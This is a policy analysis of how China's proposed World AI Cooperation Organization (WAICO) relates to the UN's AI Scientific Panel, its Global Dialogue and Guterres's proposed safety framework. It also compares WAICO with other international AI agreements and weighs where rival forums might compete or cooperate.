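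One way for an organization to get closer to the UN is to become a specialized agency, like the World Health Organization, through an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter. A specialized agency keeps its own members and budget but coordinates its work with the UN. An organization can also ask the General Assembly for observer status, which lets its officials attend and speak but not vote. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation has had that status since 2004 and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank since 2018.

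Once WAICO's treaty is in force, its most likely route to a formal relationship with the UN is observer status in the General Assembly. The Assembly usually grants this status by consensus, and a few objecting states have delayed some applicants for years, but no country can veto an application that goes to a vote. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, with only the United States voting against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Observer status would not make WAICO accountable to the UN.

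Chinese officials describe a division of labor between WAICO and the UN. Wang Yi told Guterres in Shanghai that WAICO's three purposes were AI that benefits people, help for the Global South, and support for the UN's "primary role", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). Two weeks later China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told diplomats in New York that WAICO would complement the UN's work, China Daily reported. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun did not mention the UN when he talked about WAICO's purpose in the answer that 曹 and 孙 reported in November, but one short reply at a press conference is weak evidence of a change.

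### Guterres's position

Chinese coverage made Guterres's support for WAICO look a little stronger than it was. Xinhua's article on WAICO's creation quoted him as saying that "Every nation needs a seat at the table" and ended the quotation there, so a reader could easily think he meant a seat at WAICO. In the text that the UN published, Guterres went on to say that "the table has now been built" through the UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

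Guterres may have been more modest about the Dialogue when he spoke. In the UN's machine-made transcript, he says that the table "is now being built". The transcript is imperfect, rendering WAICO as "WIKO", but the two phrases sound different enough that he probably changed the line. The Dialogue had met only once by then.

He described WAICO as the "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative, which was friendly but only explained where the organization came from. He could not have given it a place in the UN system on his own authority. According to the Chinese ministry's account of his meeting with Wang, he promised that the UN would support WAICO "in playing an important role". That is China's paraphrase of a private conversation, and his public speech contains no such promise.

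Guterres also asked China, his host and the payer of about a fifth of the UN's regular budget, to support a planned Global Fund for AI and a UN-backed network of training centers. More than 20 countries, including China, had already nominated centers for the network. Both projects overlap with WAICO's main work. His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, was blunter at Fu's briefing in New York, saying the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance". Guterres seems to have welcomed WAICO as a source of training and technology but wanted the UN to keep the job of bringing all governments together.

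### The Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the UN's two AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, on 26 August 2025, exactly a month after Li Qiang proposed WAICO. Governments had already agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to set up both bodies, so China knew they were planned when it made its proposal.

Under the Assembly's resolution 79/325, the Panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they summarize existing research in a report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. They do not run experiments or inspect companies, and military AI is outside the remit of the Panel, the Dialogue and WAICO.

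The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, ahead of a full one in 2027. The United Nations (2026) summarized the report as warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Tanner and colleagues report that Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence.

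An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly. The Panel estimated that the length of software task AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months. By November, the research group METR had measured a doubling time of about 3.6 months on its own set of tasks, which are largely software tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The Panel partly makes up for this by publishing shorter briefs. A brief published on 22 November found that models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

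### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is held for one or two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its agenda covers most of AI governance, including safety, human rights, open-source models, gaps in capacity and the compatibility of national rules. The co-chairs write a summary, and governments do not negotiate a text. The co-chairs of the 2027 session must also consult governments to find a common understanding of the priorities.

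More than 3,000 people attended the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues and the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) both say that all 193 UN members took part, but 163 is the organizers' count. Guterres later said that the session was the first discussion of AI for 111 of the countries present, allAfrica reports. He presumably meant the first in a specialized AI forum, since the General Assembly had been adopting resolutions on AI since 2024. Even so, the figure is a strong argument for the Dialogue, because no other forum has brought in so many newcomers.

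Its main idea was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that this could help countries agree on safety baselines, but cannot constrain the United States or China, or compete with WAICO and Pax Silica. Some specialists at the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize found the Geneva talks abstract.

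The Dialogue's future is somewhat uncertain. The resolution provides for yearly meetings but names venues only for 2026 and 2027, and some of those specialists understood the Dialogue's mandate to cover just one more session. The Assembly can revise both bodies' mandates at its session opening in September 2027.

### How China and the United States behaved

The United States opposed both bodies. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

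China voted for the UN's 40-member scientific panel on the impact of AI, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), and its delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". In Geneva, China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke on the same subject in remarks on "Bridging AI Divides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

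The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists both Jian Wang of China and Martha Palmer of the United States among its members, and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* counts two American nominees. Experts from both countries could take part because Panel members do not represent their governments.

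China has been the stronger supporter of the UN's AI work, but it has had to give up little so far. Neither body can inspect a Chinese laboratory or delay the release of a Chinese model. Guterres's latest proposal could eventually require more of China.

### The call for a global framework

Guterres had opened the Geneva session by describing AI as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown that the UN hosted with Barbados, he proposed that governments agree on shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, with support for countries that could not manage this alone.

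UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to establish AI safety safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The UN's news service, in a report carried by allAfrica, described a call to "begin discussions", which is easier to satisfy. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to push for safeguards.

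The framework would be voluntary. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Gill said beforehand that "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. A voluntary framework is easier to agree on, but it is hard to see how independent oversight would work without legal force. If a laboratory refused to let evaluators test a model, only its own government, or a government that controlled an important market, could force it to.

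The next day Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the Dialogue and the Panel to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Reports of his remarks there and in Bridgetown don't mention any role for WAICO in the plan. The organizers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend in Bridgetown, but neither government seems to have endorsed the framework by early December.

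### Other AI agreements

Governments and companies have made many other AI agreements, and very few of them are treaties.

| Agreement or body | Members or supporters | Binding? | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 founding members by China's count | Treaty, not known to be in force | Capacity building, cooperation, aligning standards |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | No | Summarize research |
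| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | No | Discuss AI governance |
| Guterres's framework | Proposed for all states | No | Common safety baseline and testing |
| OECD AI principles | 38 OECD members and some others | No | Guide national policy |
| Global Partnership on AI | 44 countries in 2024 | No | Joint policy work, hosted by the OECD |
| Council of Europe convention | More than a dozen signatories | Yes, once in force, for states that ratify | Protect rights, democracy and the rule of law |
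| BRICS statement, July 2025 | 10 or 11 members, depending on how Saudi Arabia counts | No | State a common position |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation declaration, September 2025 | 10 members | No | State a common position |
| White House accord, September 2026 | US government and AI companies | No | Safety controls and audits at companies |
| Norway–Finland call, 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission | No | Keep frontier models under control |
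| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 leaders of states and governments, 11 from AI companies | No | Outside testing and shared incident alerts |

The Council of Europe's convention is the closest thing to a rival treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and, under President Biden, the United States. It takes effect at least three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Magliveras counted no ratifications by August 2026, so it was almost certainly not in force in early December. WAICO's agreement needs only three ratifications and could enter into force first, despite opening for signature 22 months later.

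The OECD's work is also voluntary but more practical. The OECD has a common way of classifying AI incidents and runs the reporting system through which companies explain how they apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. Tanner and colleagues note that an updated version of that system came out in May 2026. WAICO has nothing similar yet. Its members could use the OECD's incident categories without joining the OECD, though some might dislike borrowing from a group of mostly rich countries.

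The BRICS and Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) texts are closer to WAICO in outlook. BRICS leaders put the UN at the center of AI governance, and SCO leaders, meeting in Tianjin two months later, asserted every country's equal right to develop and use AI. India supported the BRICS text alongside China but stayed out of the Chinese-hosted WAICO.

The White House accord involves the fewest governments but has the most direct connection to frontier laboratories. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), and other countries have no say in them.

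The Paris Call began on 9 November with six countries and ten companies, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron gave the larger figures in the table two weeks later. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signers. Macron wants to make market access conditional on agreement with the Call's principles. That would give the Call some force, but nobody has adopted the rule.

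### Scientific assessment

Whether WAICO complements or competes with these efforts depends on the function. In science it competes very little, because no public account of the agreement mentions it having its own scientific panel. But if WAICO published a rival assessment that, for example, played down the risk of losing control of AI, governments could choose whichever report suited them, and the UN Panel would lose much of its value as a shared reference.

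A second report is not always a waste, however. The International AI Safety Report, which a separate group of experts produces, covers many of the same risks as the Panel's, and specialists at the Brookings discussion thought the overlap had helped different forums converge. (Bengio chairs both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.)

WAICO could help most by producing evidence that the Panel lacks. The Panel can only review existing research, and little has been done on how models behave in most African languages. WAICO could test the same medical chatbot in Amharic, Bemba and Lao and publish the findings. The Panel could use the results in its next report, as long as WAICO's researchers disclosed their methods and any failures of Chinese models.

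### Safety rules

There are no binding global safety rules for WAICO to undermine. It could compete with Guterres's framework if it adopted weaker tests of its own, because a company could then advertise WAICO's approval and ignore stricter tests. But WAICO could also help the framework. If its Council recommended the framework's tests, up to 38 governments would share a position on them, and Chinese laboratories would find it harder to dismiss the tests as Western.

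One advantage of rival forums is that they could start sooner than a single body, which the United States and China could take years to join. The US government rejects global governance of AI but has persuaded American laboratories to accept audits, and the Chinese government can regulate Chinese laboratories. Two separate systems would still protect people, provided that the auditors on each side measured dangerous abilities in roughly the same way.

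If WAICO added another system for incident alerts, a warning could easily reach only some of the countries at risk. The Paris Call's supporters plan to share alerts among themselves, and Washington has proposed a separate system with Beijing. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados told an interviewer in Bridgetown that a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. If the same agent could also attack banks in Zambia, Barbados would need to know whom to tell, and Zambia would need to know where to look for the alert.

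Poor countries would suffer most from this. Gill, citing the World Bank, said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Six teams cannot monitor several alert systems that each define an incident differently. WAICO would do better to pass its members' reports to a shared system than to build its own.

### Technical standards

WAICO and the UN are most likely to compete over standards, because the treaty makes aligning them one of WAICO's tasks and the subject is also on the agenda of the UN's Dialogue. Duplication would also cost companies more in standards than in other areas. Chatham House argues that common evaluation methods would let developers in poorer countries show that they comply with several countries' rules without paying for certification each time.

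Chatham House describes the UN's role as providing "translation keys" between different systems of rules. Some arithmetic shows why a common key is useful. If n systems have to recognize each other's tests directly, somebody has to compare every pair:

number of comparisons = n(n − 1) / 2

Comparing every system with every other takes 10 comparisons for five systems and 45 for ten. Comparing each with one shared reference instead takes only one comparison per system. The real savings would be smaller, because some rules have no equivalent elsewhere. For example, a Chinese requirement to refuse political questions has no counterpart in EU law, so a shared reference can't match it to an EU rule.

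WAICO could reduce this work or add to it. If its members replaced many national tests with one that matched a shared reference, a Kenyan company could use the same paperwork to sell in Brazil and perhaps in Europe. If the WAICO test didn't match tests used elsewhere, the company would need a second certificate to sell outside the bloc.

At the Geneva session, Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House lists what this could include: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. WAICO's members could adopt all of these without giving up control of their own laws.

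China already works on shared AI testing inside the UN system. Tanner and colleagues report that at the International Telecommunication Union's July summit, a Chinese government research academy invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. If that project succeeds, WAICO will have less reason to write its own tests. It would be a bad sign if China moved the work to WAICO in Shanghai, where American and European experts have no seat.

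### Training and computing power

Rival forums could help most with capacity building, because demand far exceeds supply. If China and the UN both train engineers in Lusaka, Zambia gets more engineers. A government with two offers can also bargain for better terms, and is less exposed if one supplier withdraws. Moses Jeres, of Zambia's UN mission, said at Fu's briefing that computing power was the binding constraint for most African countries, and that the Shanghai promises on it were "of real consequence".

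Competition has drawbacks even here. Each program has its own application forms, reports and visiting delegations, which take up a small ministry's time. Donors can also leave a country with incompatible systems, such as Chinese servers in one hospital and American cloud software in the next.

WAICO and the UN may compete for money too. The Panel and the Dialogue rely on the UN's existing resources and voluntary donations, whereas WAICO's members will owe annual dues. Guterres's Global Fund would need large new contributions, and China might prefer to pay for courses in Shanghai under its own name. China has nominated a center for the UN's network, a modest sign that it will fund some of both.

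Shared computing would be a good test of whether WAICO and the United Nations can work together. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In the Caribbean, Dominica has signed the Shanghai agreement but Barbados has not. A pool serving both could use Chinese money and UN management, but only if China did not limit its help to WAICO members and the United States did not object to the chips.
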